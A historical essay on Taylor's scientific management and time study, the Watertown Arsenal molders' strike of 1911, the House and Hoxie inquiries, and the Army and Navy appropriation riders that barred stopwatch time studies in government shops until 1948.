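# Scientific management, the labor backlash against it, and the oversight of AI

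## What was time study, and what counts as constraining it?

Scientific management, or Taylorism, is a system of factory management in which managers work out how workers should do each job and how long it should take. The American engineer Frederick W. Taylor (1856–1915) developed it in Pennsylvania steel and machine works between the 1880s and 1901 and spent the rest of his life promoting it. Its best-known tool was time study. An observer timed the separate parts of a job with a stopwatch and used the readings to calculate a standard time, which was how long a worker would be allowed for the job. Managers then used that figure to set pace and pay.

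American unions resisted with strikes and complaints to Congress. They won a legal ban on the stopwatch in government shops and later wrote limits on pace and methods into their contracts. In Germany and some other countries, employees gained legal rights to share in management decisions. Employers now use software to assign tasks, measure performance and recommend discipline, a practice called algorithmic management. Taylor's opponents had to work out what sort of body could change what managers do with a technique they find profitable, and algorithmic management has revived that problem. People who want broader oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) face it too.

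### What Taylor's system contained

Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, which first appeared as an engineering paper in 1903, called the study of job times "by far the most important element in scientific management". In January 1912, however, he told a House committee that scientific management was not time study, nor any of the other devices associated with it, but "a complete mental revolution" among workers and managers alike. The historian Daniel Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, reads this claim partly as salesmanship and partly as a defense against critics of piecemeal installations. The system did include more than time study. Taylor gave his clients cost accounts that managers could act on, and controls that showed them what was happening on the shop floor. He also wanted a planning department to plan the work, written instruction cards for the men, and specialized foremen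 who each looked after one thing, such as machine speeds or inspection.

Taylor's reason was that managers did not know how long work took. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) wrote that a factory of 500 to 1,000 men might hold twenty or thirty trades, and that the men in each had learned their methods by word of mouth and by watching one another. Most foremen had been first-class workers, but they knew far less than their men did collectively, so a manager could only coax them. Under scientific management, managers took on a new duty, which Taylor liked to call a burden. They would gather the workers' traditional knowledge, classify it, and reduce it to rules. Planners would then write out each man's work at least a day ahead, including "the exact time allowed for doing it".

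By timing jobs, managers learned what only the workers had known about the work, and they got a number they could enforce. Before Taylor introduced his methods at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, where he started in 1878, the men and the management had roughly equal say in how fast work should go. Managers relied on old job records and shrewd guesses, while the men deliberately worked slowly. Taylor blamed this divided control for most of the quarreling in industry and set out to end it. Under his system, he wrote, "the control of the speed problem rests entirely with the management". Anyone who tries to constrain time study is asking management to give up some of that control.

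### How a time study works

Pigage and Tucker (1954), in *Motion and Time Study*, a University of Illinois bulletin for managers and unions, describe how time study was done at mid-century. Their example is a man drilling a pin hole in a small metal part. The engineer first fixes the method, because a time applies to only one way of doing the job, and records the tools, workplace layout and lighting. He then divides the job into elements with clear end points. The drilling job has three: putting the finished piece aside and fetching the next, clamping it and bringing down the drill, and drilling the hole. He times each element over several cycles and averages the readings. For the first element, ten readings ranged from 0.05 to 0.08 minutes and averaged 0.06.

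Two corrections follow. The man under observation may have been quick or slow, so the engineer compares his pace with a normal pace, which counts as 100 percent, and multiplies the average time by this rating. Nobody works a whole shift without stopping, either, so the engineer adds an allowance, a percentage for rest, personal needs and unavoidable delays:

standard time = observed time × pace rating × (1 + allowance)

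Suppose the observed time is 0.50 minutes, the rating 110 percent and the allowance 15 percent. A worker at normal pace should then need 0.50 × 1.10 = 0.55 minutes, and the standard time is 0.55 × 1.15 = 0.6325 minutes, or about 95 pieces an hour. Now let a second observer watch the same man and read the same 0.50 minutes on the watch, but think him a little quicker, and rate him at 120 percent. The standard time comes out at 0.69 minutes, or about 87 pieces an hour. (A higher rating gives everyone else more time, since it treats the man on the day as unusually fast.)

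| Pace rating | Time at normal pace (minutes) | Standard time with 15% allowance (minutes) | Pieces an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.575 | 104 |
| 110% | 0.55 | 0.6325 | 95 |
| 120% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 87 |

A worker who turns out 90 pieces an hour falls short of the standard under one observer and beats it under the other, even though the job, the machine and the watch are the same. Changing the allowance also changes the standard. If the rating stays at 110 percent, raising the allowance from 15 to 20 percent lowers the standard from about 95 pieces an hour to about 91.

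Pigage and Tucker, who taught the technique and had no wish to discredit it, conceded that no rating method had yet removed human judgment. They advised firms to train raters with film loops of typical jobs, and thought management and labor should ideally agree on what pace counted as normal. The advice is sensible, but it implies that normal pace is a convention that somebody has to settle. Even when an engineer reads his watch to the hundredth of a minute, his opinion of the worker's pace can change the result by nearly a tenth.

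Formal pace rating of this kind came after Taylor, who used his judgment at other steps. He preferred to time only "first-class men" working at their best, and then estimated how far an average man would fall short of them. He then chose a task somewhere between the two. Taylor openly said that this choice should depend largely on the local labor market, so the task could be high in Philadelphia, where good men were plentiful, and perhaps lower in a small country town with little skilled labor. Because the task varied with the supply of workers, it was not a law of nature. At the Bethlehem steel works, where he was a consultant from 1898 to 1901, he deliberately made the yard laborers' tasks so severe that no more than one in five could keep up.

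The allowance for rest had no firmer basis. Taylor admitted that the share of the day to set aside for it was among the hardest things to decide, and his most famous example illustrates the difficulty. Snow, in *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, recounts that in March 1899 two of Taylor's assistants had ten fast men load pig iron as quickly as they could. Over a full day, their rate would have come to more than 75 tons a man. The assistants knew that nobody could keep this up, so they cut the figure by 40 percent, to about 45 tons. Snow sees no reason for choosing 40 percent, and a cut of 55 percent would have left about 34 tons. In *Principles* the figure became 47 or 48 tons, and Taylor assured readers that he and his colleagues had gone over their work several times until they were absolutely sure.

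The economist Robert Hoxie pressed the same objection to time study in the 1910s. Taylor did not concede it. When he testified before the federal Commission on Industrial Relations in April 1914, its counsel, William O. Thompson, asked him who finally decided whether a workman's objection was sound. "This code of laws decides it," Taylor answered, meaning the laws that his investigators had found. Thompson replied that a code of laws was inanimate and could not decide anything, and Taylor's own books support his point.

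A time built up from measured elements was probably a better guide to setting rates than the older methods. Under those methods, as Taylor complained with some justice, one rate might be based on a good man working near his top speed and the next on a poor man working at a third or a quarter of his own, and the workers had to live with the difference. But the measured time was still an estimate, made by someone who worked for the employer.

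### Rate cuts, speed-up and working slowly

The estimate mattered because pay depended on it. A worker who gets 2 cents a piece and makes 100 pieces a day earns $2.00. If he finds a quicker way and makes 150, he earns $3.00. His employer, who thinks $2.00 a day is about right for a man of that class, might then lower the rate to 1⅓ cents, so that the worker has to make 150 pieces for the money he used to earn with 100. This is called rate cutting. Speed-up is the wider term, and covers any rise in the required pace without a matching rise in pay. A manager can speed up work without changing anyone's wage rate. If he lowers the 120 percent rating in the worked example to 110 percent, everyone on the job has to make 95 pieces an hour instead of 87.

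Workers expected rate cuts and held back their output to avoid them. Taylor called this "soldiering", and his account of it is more sympathetic than his reputation would suggest. He wrote that practically every employer has in mind a maximum that each class of worker should earn. Each man soon learns the figure, and older workers teach younger ones not to set records. After two or three cuts, a man is grimly determined to have no more. Taylor also calculated how much a worker could gain by hiding his speed. In his example, two men earning 20 cents an hour are given a new job that takes one hour at full speed. One stretches it to four hours and the other finishes in an hour and a half, and the employer takes those times as their standards. Later both do the job in an hour, under a plan that pays each man a premium of a third of the wages saved against his standard. The man who stretched the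 job earns 40 cents, and the honest man earns about 23.

As a new gang boss at Midvale, Taylor fought what he called a war of about three years against men he counted as friends, firing some and cutting the wages of others. According to Snow, he admitted to them that he would also fight to keep output down if he were in their place.

Taylor's remedy was to find the true time for a job, pay well above the going wage to anyone who met it, and leave the rate alone afterwards. In the pig-iron case, a man's daily load went from 12½ tons to 47 and his pay from $1.15 to $1.85. He got about 61 percent more money for nearly four times the work, and the labor cost of a ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4. Taylor thought both sides gained. The weak point, as Snow stresses, is that nothing held the employer to the bargain. Taylor urged employers not to cut rates but could not make them comply, and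 competition gave them a constant reason to cut, since prices would tend to fall as output rose across an industry.

Early in 1913, managers at Firestone Tire & Rubber told Robert Holmes, an employee with no experience of time study and no contact with Taylor's circle, to find out why the tire workers were earning so much. Holmes spent a day with a stopwatch and decided that the piece rates were too high. The managers cut them, and the workers walked out in what Nelson calls the industry's most serious labor conflict before the 1930s. Nelson finds some tendency to cut rates this way even among the firms that Taylor's own associates advised. The prospect of such cuts set off the strike at Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory in Massachusetts.

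### How far the system spread

Many factories that adopted scientific management never used time study. Between 1901 and 1915, by Nelson's count, Taylor's associates introduced the system in nearly 200 American businesses, of which 181 were factories. The consultants spent most of their effort on machines, tools, schedules, the routing of materials, and records. In a third of the factories, these changes alone caused so much controversy that nobody undertook time study. In others, such as the Franklin Automobile Company and several textile mills, the consultants did little beyond improving schedules and routing. At least half of the employees in the 181 factories were, in Nelson's view, essentially onlookers. They may have waited less for materials, or found that their foreman had lost some authority, but they went on working much as before. Nelson's earlier *Scientific Management, Systematic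 Management, and Labor, 1880–1915* (1974) also found that the system in practice only superficially resembled what Taylor and his disciples described.

The count of 181 draws on a survey by C. Bertrand Thompson, a Harvard Business School instructor who visited about 80 of the firms, so some of the detail is second-hand. More seriously, it leaves out employers like Firestone, who bought a stopwatch but had no interest in the rest of Taylor's system. Nelson writes that the tendency to use time study for rate cuts was far more pronounced outside Taylor's circle. The count is therefore a poor measure of what workers feared, though it is a fair measure of Taylor's system.

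Time study reached many more workplaces after Taylor's death. Charles Bedaux, a French-born consultant, sold a system that expressed every job in units he called Bs, each combining a fraction of a minute of work with a fraction of a minute of rest. Sixty Bs an hour was normal performance, and his engineers thought 80 entirely possible. Steven Kreis, in a chapter of Nelson's book, traces the firm's growth from 3 client plants in 1918 to 632 in 1931. More than 500 British firms had used the system by 1945. British workers responded with 36 reported stoppages and strikes between 1929 and 1939, two of which lasted more than four months.

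Scholars have long disputed whether any of this took the skill out of work. Harry Braverman argued that it did, because managers had taken over the thinking and left workers to carry out instructions. His 1974 book on work under capitalism drew many sociologists into the argument, and his school relies heavily on Taylor's line about gathering up workers' knowledge. Nelson replies that these critics extrapolated from *Principles* and did not look at the plants. By his reading of the surviving records, scientific management did not change the level of skill that production required. The most highly skilled workers lost some managerial functions they had exercised in practice, and some unskilled jobs disappeared as better scheduling and new machinery reduced the need for gangs of laborers.

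Braverman did have grounds for his view of what Taylor wanted. Taylor wrote that almost any job that repeats often enough should go to a trained laborer and not to a mechanic, however much dexterity it takes. Nelson himself grants that individual workers had less discretion, particularly in plants where managers used time studies to set piece rates or schedule production. Much of the quarrel is therefore about whether "skill" means the difficulty of the task or the freedom to decide how to do it. Nelson has the better evidence on difficulty, at least for the early plants, but the two disagree less about freedom than they seem to. Nelson also thinks the argument over skill has obscured more serious charges, namely speed-ups, rate cuts and the dismissal of workers who were no better than average. These charges matter more for anyone interested in remedies, because a contract or a law can address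 them directly and a historian can check whether it did.

### What counts as a constraint

A constraint on managers should mean a lasting change in how they use a technique. A strike by itself does not meet that definition, and neither does a legal right that nobody manages to use. Judging whether an institution constrained managers requires knowing what they changed, for how many workers, for how long, and what they did instead.

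A manager who loses his stopwatch can still set the pace of work from job records and guesswork, as managers did long before anyone timed it. He might also borrow times from another factory, and Taylor wanted someone to publish a handbook of standard speeds for that purpose. Sometimes only the vocabulary changes. Bedaux's British office, tired of the hostility its name aroused, told an engineer on his way to the Joseph Lucas works not to mention Bedaux there. The hated B, Bedaux's unit of work, became the "point" or the "allowed minute", and a union would have been wrong to count that as a victory.

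In a third of Nelson's 181 factories, quarrels over other changes were enough to keep time study out. A law or contract therefore deserves credit only for limiting time study more than such ordinary disputes would have anyway.

Five powers seem to help explain why some bodies constrain managers and others fail to. They are a checklist, not a tested theory, and a body could have all five without using any of them.

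- Information. People cannot contest a technique they do not know about. Taylor's colleague Sanford Thompson devised a notebook with up to three stopwatches hidden in its cover. Taylor disapproved of spying as a general policy, but he thought the device especially useful in cases where open timing "would only result in a row".
- A say before introduction. At Bethlehem the assistants asked the loaders to go on piece work three days after the trial. The men refused, and the next day, as Snow tells it, the assistants came back with orders to fire anyone who would not accept the new terms.
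- Expertise of its own. Someone who has never made a time study will struggle to show that a rating of 110 should have been 120. By the 1950s, Pigage and Tucker noted, some employee groups had trained people who made studies together with the company's engineers.
- Power to stop or change a system. Taylor conceded in 1914 that the employer chose the system and that workers had no part in choosing the investigator. His investigators would hear a worker's objections, he said, but they were under no obligation to act on them.
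- Wide and lasting coverage. An employer who keeps his rates competes with others who cut theirs. If a rule binds one plant, or lapses with one contract, he has every reason to wait it out or move the work elsewhere.

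## What did the strikes and the hearings in Congress achieve?

Watertown Arsenal, near Boston, mainly made carriages for the Army's coastal guns. *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (Westlander, 2020), a Swedish essay that draws on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor, puts the workforce at about 400. The men earned a day wage regardless of output, and they lost a good deal of time hunting for tools and materials. General William Crozier, the Army's chief of ordnance, had known Taylor for years and took a close interest in his methods. Taylor had complained in a privately circulated paper that the government's arms shops were old-fashioned and wasteful, and Crozier ordered a trial of his system at Watertown. Crozier thought the men, who had an eight-hour day and paid leave, valued their government jobs too much to strike.

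### The walkout

Taylor's associate Carl Barth started work at the arsenal in June 1909. He spent about two years on machinery and routines, according to Drury's *Scientific Management* (1915), and the arsenal offered its first bonus only in May 1911. Taylor also sent Dwight Merrick, a time-study man he had trained. Merrick timed jobs in the machine shop without protest from the machinists, then moved on to the foundry in August.

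The arsenal took the time that Merrick thought a job required and added two-thirds to get the time allowed. Every man got his day wage, and a man who beat the allowed time also got half a minute's pay for every minute he saved. Merrick's first subject in the foundry was a molder named Hendry, who had twenty years' experience and said he could not do his job properly with a man standing over him holding a watch. Merrick decided that Hendry should finish a certain small casting in 24 minutes, so the allowed time was 40. If Hendry finished in 24 minutes, he would save 16 and collect 8 minutes' extra pay, a bonus of a third.

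Hendry protested that 40 minutes was too short. A manager came over and raised the allowance to 50, which was what Hendry had taken before anyone timed him. But another molder had secretly timed Hendry too, and had made it 44 minutes. At that speed Hendry would have earned no bonus under the first allowance and about 7 percent under the second. Merrick's time and the molder's differed by 20 minutes on a job that took less than an hour. Merrick was estimating how long the job should take, while the molder had measured how long it did take, and the men had no reason to accept that Merrick, who was not a molder, knew how long it should take.

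Twenty-four molders sent the commanding officer a petition that called the stopwatch "humiliating" and "un-American in principle" and asked him to stop its use at once. They also complained that conditions in the foundry had been bad for a week or more. The next day another experienced molder refused to let Merrick time him. The arsenal dismissed him, and the rest of the molders walked out. Most accounts put the walkout on August 11, 1911. Hirose's 2014 Japanese article on Taylor's public testimony, *F. W. テイラーと二つの公聴会証言*, gives August 1 to 7, which is too early.

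The arsenal handled the strike clumsily. When the strikers' committee came to the gate, guards escorted them to the commandant's office. Managers would not let the men go to their lockers, and instead packed their work clothes into boxes and threw them into the yard. One molder said afterwards that, as far as he knew, there were no ex-convicts among them. In interviews during the strike, the men objected to being watched and to the way the arsenal set the time for rest. They also said the standards made no allowance for dangerous steps at which a careful man had to slow down. They wanted the arsenal to judge them on a day's work rather than on its separate pieces.

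They were back at work within a week. Crozier said he understood how they felt, but he kept the system. By May 1913, Drury reports, 45 percent of the work in the machine shop was on the bonus plan, though in some departments it was as little as 5 percent. That month, 210 of the arsenal's 600 employees spent some of their time on bonus jobs. In June a majority of the employees petitioned for an end to the stopwatch, and their union representatives did the same four days later. Crozier answered them at length in September but kept the stopwatches.

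The strike produced no lasting change in what managers do. The only concession on a standard time, from 40 minutes to 50, came from an argument in the foundry before anyone walked out. Crozier could truthfully say in 1913 that the arsenal had not discharged anyone for failing to earn a bonus, and that protection was worth having. But the plan had protected the men's day wage from the start. The molders had expertise, since one of them could use a watch as well as Merrick could, but they had no say over whether the Army brought in the system and no power to stop it.

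### What the Army gained

Crozier told his superiors that the system saved several times what it cost. He reported that it had saved the arsenal $49,000 in the year to June 1912, and would have saved $100,000 if the whole year had gone as well as May and June. He compared about sixty jobs done under both day wages and the bonus plan, and found that output per man was about two and a half times as high under the bonus plan. He had also cut stores of materials by $122,000.

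Historians have not accepted all of this. Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action* is the standard study of the case. According to *Lessons from scientific management of US Army arsenals*, a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, Aitken thought the savings on materials were largely bookkeeping, because the arsenal had replaced bad estimates with better ones without making its materials cheaper. He found no evidence that it got more output from a dollar's worth of raw material. Overhead costs rose by at least 10 percent because the new system needed more managers and clerks, and lower direct costs may or may not have made up for that. He found it hard to say whether the arsenal ran better or more cheaply.

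The comparison of sixty jobs is stronger evidence, but Crozier was defending a policy he had ordered, and time study did not cause all of the gain in output. Drury warned that Taylor's men usually brought new high-speed cutting steel into machine shops too, and that its effect was hard to separate from that of reorganizing the work.

The men shared in whatever gain there was. Between January 1912 and May 1913 the arsenal paid out $22,000 in bonuses. Machinists on bonus jobs averaged 24 percent above their day rate, and fewer than 4 percent of them got no bonus. Partly for this reason, Drury thought the petitions of 1913 misrepresented what the employees felt. He may have been partly right, because men sign petitions to please their workmates. But two-thirds of the employees were not on bonus work that May, and they could see the system spreading toward them. They might reasonably have feared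 that good bonuses would last only until every job had a standard.

### How the dispute reached Congress

Taylor's system had become famous only nine months before the walkout. In November 1910 Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, argued before the Interstate Commerce Commission that the railroads did not need higher freight rates because they could save the money by managing their work better. One of his witnesses said they could save a million dollars a day. A month earlier, Brandeis and several engineers had met and agreed on a single name for the method, "scientific management". Drury counted 26 magazine articles with the phrase in their titles in 1911, and none before the hearings.

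In December 1910 Crozier brought the commanders of the main arsenals to Watertown, and they recommended Taylor's system for other arsenals. In the spring of 1911 the Army took steps toward introducing it at Rock Island Arsenal. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor (AFL), and James O'Connell, president of the machinists' union, attacked the plan, and O'Connell sent a circular warning against it. Representative Irvin Pepper of Iowa introduced a resolution calling for an investigation, and the House labor committee held hearings from April 28 to May 1. Congress therefore heard complaints about the system three months before any molder at Watertown refused to be timed.

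Crozier suspected that this campaign had set off the walkout. The timing fits, but the details fit less well. O'Connell's members were machinists, and the machinists at Watertown had let Merrick time them. The men who struck were molders, who had their own union and had not told its Boston office what they were doing. They thought the standard set for them was impossible, and a workmate had been dismissed, which seems enough to explain a strike.

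The campaign did determine what became of the strike. The editor of the molders' union journal came to the arsenal that same week. The union's Boston office reported to its members of Congress and to the AFL, and union leaders urged the molders to stay in their jobs, keep a record of what happened and prepare to testify. On August 21, 1911, ten days after the walkout, the House passed Resolution 90, which set up a special committee of three to investigate the Taylor system and similar systems. A strike by a couple of dozen molders would hardly have led to an investigation on its own. The unions' lobbying probably wouldn't have either, because until the strike gave them an actual case, they could point only to what the system might do to government employees.

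The committee's chairman, William B. Wilson, had pushed the resolution through. He was a former coal miner and former secretary of the United Mine Workers, and he chaired the House labor committee. William Redfield was a Democratic manufacturer who knew scientific management well, and John Tilson, a Republican, acted as a sort of mediator. The House had asked the committee whether the system suited government works and how it affected employees' health, pay and interests. The committee spent three days at the arsenal, then heard witnesses in Boston, New York and Washington until February 1912. The record, the House of Representatives' *The Taylor and other systems of shop management* (1912), fills three volumes.

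### Taylor before the committee

Taylor was confident at first. He invited the members to visit his home and two model factories, and received a formal summons in reply. After the first hearings he wrote that the labor leaders had been "tamed in quite a wonderful way". But Wilson had read Taylor's books closely and was questioning foremen at the arsenal about them, and some could not answer.

Taylor testified for more than twelve hours over four days between January 25 and 30, 1912. According to Hirose's account of the record, he spoke for most of two days, beginning with his "mental revolution", and Wilson then questioned him on the 30th in an afternoon session and an evening session that probably ran past eleven.

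Wilson kept asking who decides how much effort a man ought to make. Taylor replied that employers and workers found the answer together by careful investigation. Wilson asked whether the essence of the system was that a shop had one master, whose orders no body of workers could interfere with. Taylor agreed that he could not allow interference, but said managers sought the workers' cooperation in every possible way. Wilson thought this kind of cooperation meant obedience. He held that no employer had the right to fix a day's work alone, and that if anyone besides the worker was to fix it, his fellow workers and the employer should do so together.

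Taylor had a weak answer to this. He said he had never opposed collective bargaining and had merely found that scientific management made it unnecessary. A worker could protect himself, he said, by refusing to work at the set pace, and managers would then look into his complaint, since under the system the two sides were "the best of friends". But five months earlier the arsenal had dismissed a molder for refusing even to let Merrick time him. Wilson also asked whether the desire for bigger profits would lead employers to follow the golden rule voluntarily. Taylor replied, "If they had any sense, they would." *Frederick W. Taylor* (Copley, 1923), the authorized biography, prints this reply at the front of its first volume.

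Wilson, the chairman, also pressed Taylor on what happened to workers who were not "first-class". Taylor wanted to define the term before answering, but Wilson would not let him until the other two members sided with Taylor. Taylor then said that a first-class man was one who was suited to his work and willing to do it. Wilson asked what became of a man who was willing but not suited. Taylor said that every such man would be first-class at some job, and that the system excluded only men who could work but would not. Wilson got no further on that point, but he did better when he asked who would carry the burden while displaced workers looked for other jobs. Taylor described how carefully his managers would study and train each man, but did not say who would carry it.

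Redfield put the molders' complaint to Taylor that the stopwatch was humiliating and un-American and set a man's nerves on edge. Taylor answered that nerves had nothing to do with it, and that workers objected because they did not want the employer to find out how long a job took. He had a point, but he knew that rate cutting was common, which gave the men reason to keep the secret. At the end, Wilson asked whether he knew of any shop that used scientific management and also bargained collectively, and Taylor could not think of one.

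The hearings got answers from Taylor that a strike could not have, because strikers could not make him or Crozier's officers answer questions for hours in front of a stenographer. The hearings also gave the unions more information than they had ever had, and gave workers at the arsenal an audience outside it. But the three congressmen could not order the Army to stop using stopwatches.

The committee's seven-page report, which the government catalog lists as *Wilson, W. B. Report* (1912), came out on March 9, 1912. In it the members gave what Drury calls "guarded approval" to some features of scientific management, condemned others, and recommended no legislation. This was a cautious result given who the chairman was, perhaps because three such different men had to agree on it.

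Opponents of the system had to go back to Congress with bills of their own. Machinists in Denver, for example, petitioned for two measures that the *Congressional Record* (1912) describes as "the anti-Taylor system bills". In March 1913 two of the three investigators joined the cabinet, Wilson as secretary of labor and Redfield as secretary of commerce. When a majority of the Watertown workforce petitioned that June, they still got only a long reply from Crozier.

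### The Hoxie inquiry

Congress had by then also created a Commission on Industrial Relations to look into the causes of labor unrest. It had nine members, including at least three employers and at least three union representatives. One of the union representatives was James O'Connell, who had written the circular against Taylor's system. In April 1914 the commission held four days of hearings on efficiency systems, and Taylor testified for more than four hours. The two sides disagreed so sharply about what happened inside the shops that the commission sent investigators into them.

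It chose Robert Hoxie, a University of Chicago economist, to lead the work. According to McCann's *Robert Franklin Hoxie*, he is most closely associated with the study of trade unionism. His two assistants were John Frey, the AFL's choice, who edited the molders' union journal, and Robert Valentine, who was supposed to represent management. Valentine called himself an industrial counselor and advised on relations between employers and workers. The three visited about thirty-five shops. Taylor, his rivals or their followers had organized nearly all of them, so these shops should have been the best examples of scientific management.

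Hoxie and his fellow investigators found that the practice of scientific management varied widely and fell well short of the theory. Hoxie listed seventeen matters that could alter the result of a time study. Somebody had to choose the worker to be timed, decide how many readings were enough, throw out the ones that looked abnormal, rate the worker's pace and set the allowance for rest. The employer's instructions to the time-study man could also affect the result. Hoxie thought that replacing guesses with accurate knowledge was a real gain for industry, but he objected to the claim that science had settled these questions and left workers with nothing to discuss.

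Hirose's *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*, a second Japanese article, describes Hoxie's conclusions about unions. Taylor thought a shop was democratic if everyone in it, including the employer, obeyed the same scientific laws, while unions thought it was democratic if workers could bargain. Hoxie proposed judging a shop by how much chance workers actually had to speak up and get what they asked for. He found very few managers who were democratic in this sense. Some believed they were but turned out to be benevolent despots, and a larger number behaved like ordinary employers. Most shops had no proper way of hearing grievances.

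In articles published in 1916, Hoxie went further, arguing that scientific management could work fully only if methods kept changing, while the unions of his day depended on stable conditions, with settled trades and rates. If the system spread everywhere, he believed, it would end effective unionism as it then existed. He nevertheless thought the trend was unstoppable and that society needed "not repression, but supplement", meaning ways to give workers back some of what they lost as jobs became narrower.

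The commission did not issue Hoxie's book, *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915), though people often call it the Hoxie report. Frank Walsh, the commission's chairman, dismissed Hoxie partway through the work. The three investigators did submit a report, but the commission never printed it, and Walsh later said that their papers were only individual opinions because the commission had not had time to approve them. Hoxie took his material to John Commons, a labor economist on the commission, who urged him to publish. Hoxie feared that critics would call the work unfinished, and the book was an interim account. He died by suicide in June 1916, and Commons came to regret having pressed him.

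Hoxie's investigation drew severe criticism. Taylor had told Hoxie that Valentine lacked the experience to speak for scientific management, but Hoxie took him anyway. Frey later wrote that Taylor's engineers had accepted Valentine as their representative, which Nyland (1996), in *Taylorism, John R. Commons, and the Hoxie report*, regards as untrue. Charles Mixter, an economist who had become a time-study man, called both of Hoxie's assistants "out and out labor men" and complained that Hoxie tested Taylor's principles in shops that did not follow them. Dexter Kimball, who was friendlier, thought Hoxie relied too much on what people told him and too little on his own knowledge of the methods. Mary Gilson remembered that the investigators held a short interview in her factory's office, promised to come back and never did. She still thought managers should read Hoxie's book to learn what to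 avoid.

The complaint about Valentine is fair, but Mixter takes it too far. Valentine counted Taylor's followers among his friends and disagreed with them mainly in thinking that employees should consent to the system. Harlow Person, of the Taylor Society, made the best criticism when he said that Hoxie should have compared scientific management with the way other factories were run, instead of with an industrial democracy that did not yet exist. This weakens the findings on democracy, because ordinary foremen in 1915 weren't democratic either. It does much less harm to the findings on time study. Anyone could check whether the seventeen choices were real, whatever Valentine's sympathies, and Taylor had admitted to some of them in print.

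An expert inquiry could thus show where opinion entered the stopwatch method, which neither the strikers nor the congressmen had managed to do. But it depended on the commission to give its findings any official weight, and the commission split into factions. Basil Manly, who ran the commission's research, summarized the investigation in a report that only Walsh and the three union members signed. His version was harsher than Hoxie's. Both men called scientific management autocratic in practice, but Manly left out Hoxie's statement that he would consider later whether it was "fundamentally and inevitably so". The other five commissioners signed a rival report with no section on scientific management. Congress mostly dismissed the commission, according to *Expert Advice* (2017), a chapter on the episode.

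In March 1915, without waiting for the commission's report, which came that August, the House made the Senate accept a ban on spending Army and Navy money on time study or bonuses.

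## What did the ban on stopwatches in government shops achieve?

The ban was a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to a spending law. It appeared in *An Act Making appropriations for the support of the Army* (1915), which became law on March 4 and funded the Army for the year beginning July 1. The rider is one long sentence between a grant for the militia's artillery shells and the travel allowance of the Ordnance Department's civilian staff.

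Its main part, the pay clause, stopped the Army from using this money to pay any officer, foreman or other person in charge of a government employee's work for time spent making, or ordering someone else to make, a time study of that employee "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device". A bonus clause ruled out any "premium or bonus or cash reward" on top of regular wages, except for suggestions that improved the running of a government plant. Anyone who broke the rule also lost the right to claim payment for the work he did while breaking it.

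### Why Congress used its control of money

Federal workers had fewer ways to resist than workers in private factories. Agencies had no duty to negotiate with their unions, which gained bargaining rights only through President Kennedy's 1962 executive order, according to *Studying the History of Federal Workers*, which centers on the navy yards. Federal workers did sometimes strike, as at the Norfolk navy yard in 1912, again over scientific management. But their unions were strongest in Washington, where they had already won the ten-hour and then the eight-hour day.

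Under the rider, the officers who paid out public money could no longer lawfully pay a supervisor for the time he spent timing a molder, and they had to account for their payments to Treasury auditors. If Congress had instead made time study in government shops an offense, a prosecutor would have had to bring a case against an officer for following the chief of ordnance's orders, and a court would have had to settle what counted as a time study. Read literally, the rider's penalty was small, since a foreman who spent an afternoon with a stopwatch lost an afternoon's pay. But General Crozier could no longer make timing part of anyone's job, because he had no money to pay for it.

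A rider was also easier to pass than a separate bill. The Army needed money every year, so the House could hold out for a condition in the spending bill. A president who disliked the condition could block it only by vetoing the whole spending bill.

A rider lapses with its spending law, so the unions' allies in Congress had to renew the ban each year. A rider also restricts only the money in the same act. Congress paid for coastal gun carriages, Watertown's main product, through separate fortifications acts, so the Army act alone might not keep stopwatches out of the arsenal. By February 1917, *An Act Making appropriations for fortifications and other works of defense* (1917) also contained the pay and bonus clauses.

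In that act, Congress attached the clauses to a sentence about running the government arsenals at their most economical rate. Crozier must have disliked this, because he believed that time study was what made an arsenal economical.

### Renewal and end

Thirty-two years after the first rider, Congress (1947) put almost the same pay and bonus clauses into the Navy's spending law for the year to June 1948. By then a contract clause also barred the Navy from paying outside firms to make time studies. It was presumably added because the 1915 pay clause applied to people in charge of the work, and so did not cover hired consultants.

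A year later Congress dropped the pay clause. The *Department of the Navy Appropriation Act, 1949* (1948), which covered the year from July 1, 1948, still barred the Navy from paying its employees bonuses or hiring a firm to time them, but it did not prevent the Navy's own supervisors from using a stopwatch.

| Measure | Pay clause (no pay for supervisors while timing) | Contract clause (no outside time studies) | Bonus clause |
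|---|---|---|---|
| Army act, March 1915 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fortifications act, February 1917 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Navy act, July 1947 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Navy act, June 1948 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fogarty's bill, May 1949 | No | Yes | Yes |

On May 24, 1949, five weeks before the 1948 act expired, Representative John Fogarty of Rhode Island introduced *H. R. 4839* (1949). The bill copied the narrower wording of the 1948 act and would not have restored the old ban. It would have made the contract and bonus clauses permanent while still letting the Navy's supervisors time their own workers. It went to the Committee on Armed Services.

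For Navy supervisors, the ban ended on June 30, 1948, though histories often give the date as 1949. Other acts funded the Army, so its ban may have ended at a different time.

### What supervisors did instead

The ban's effect inside the shops is harder to establish than what happened in Congress. *Studying the History of Federal Workers* says the law effectively blocked Taylorism in government agencies with civilian workers. This is probably right about stopwatches but too broad about the rest of the system, since planning departments, tool rooms, routing and cost accounts all stayed legal. The same account describes the law as a ban on time clocks, although Congress did not mention them, and adds that the Navy used scientific management consultants to organize procedures on its warships.

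The wording also seems to have let managers keep the kind of job records they had relied on before Taylor. Congress forbade time studies of a job "between the starting and completion thereof", which sounds like Merrick standing over Hendry with a watch. A clerk who noted that a job began at nine and ended at eleven, as a shop must to know its costs, was arguably doing something else.

The Navy later made this systematic. Edward Dewey, who had helped run the Navy's systems for measuring work, sorts standards into three kinds in *Work Measurement of Navy Supply Functions* (1968). A supervisor can set a standard by rule of thumb, from experience. An analyst can set a statistical standard by dividing the hours a group has worked by the amount it has produced. An engineered standard comes from detailed study of the job, with a stopwatch or some other precise method. The pay clause was an obstacle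 only to standards that depended on a stopwatch.

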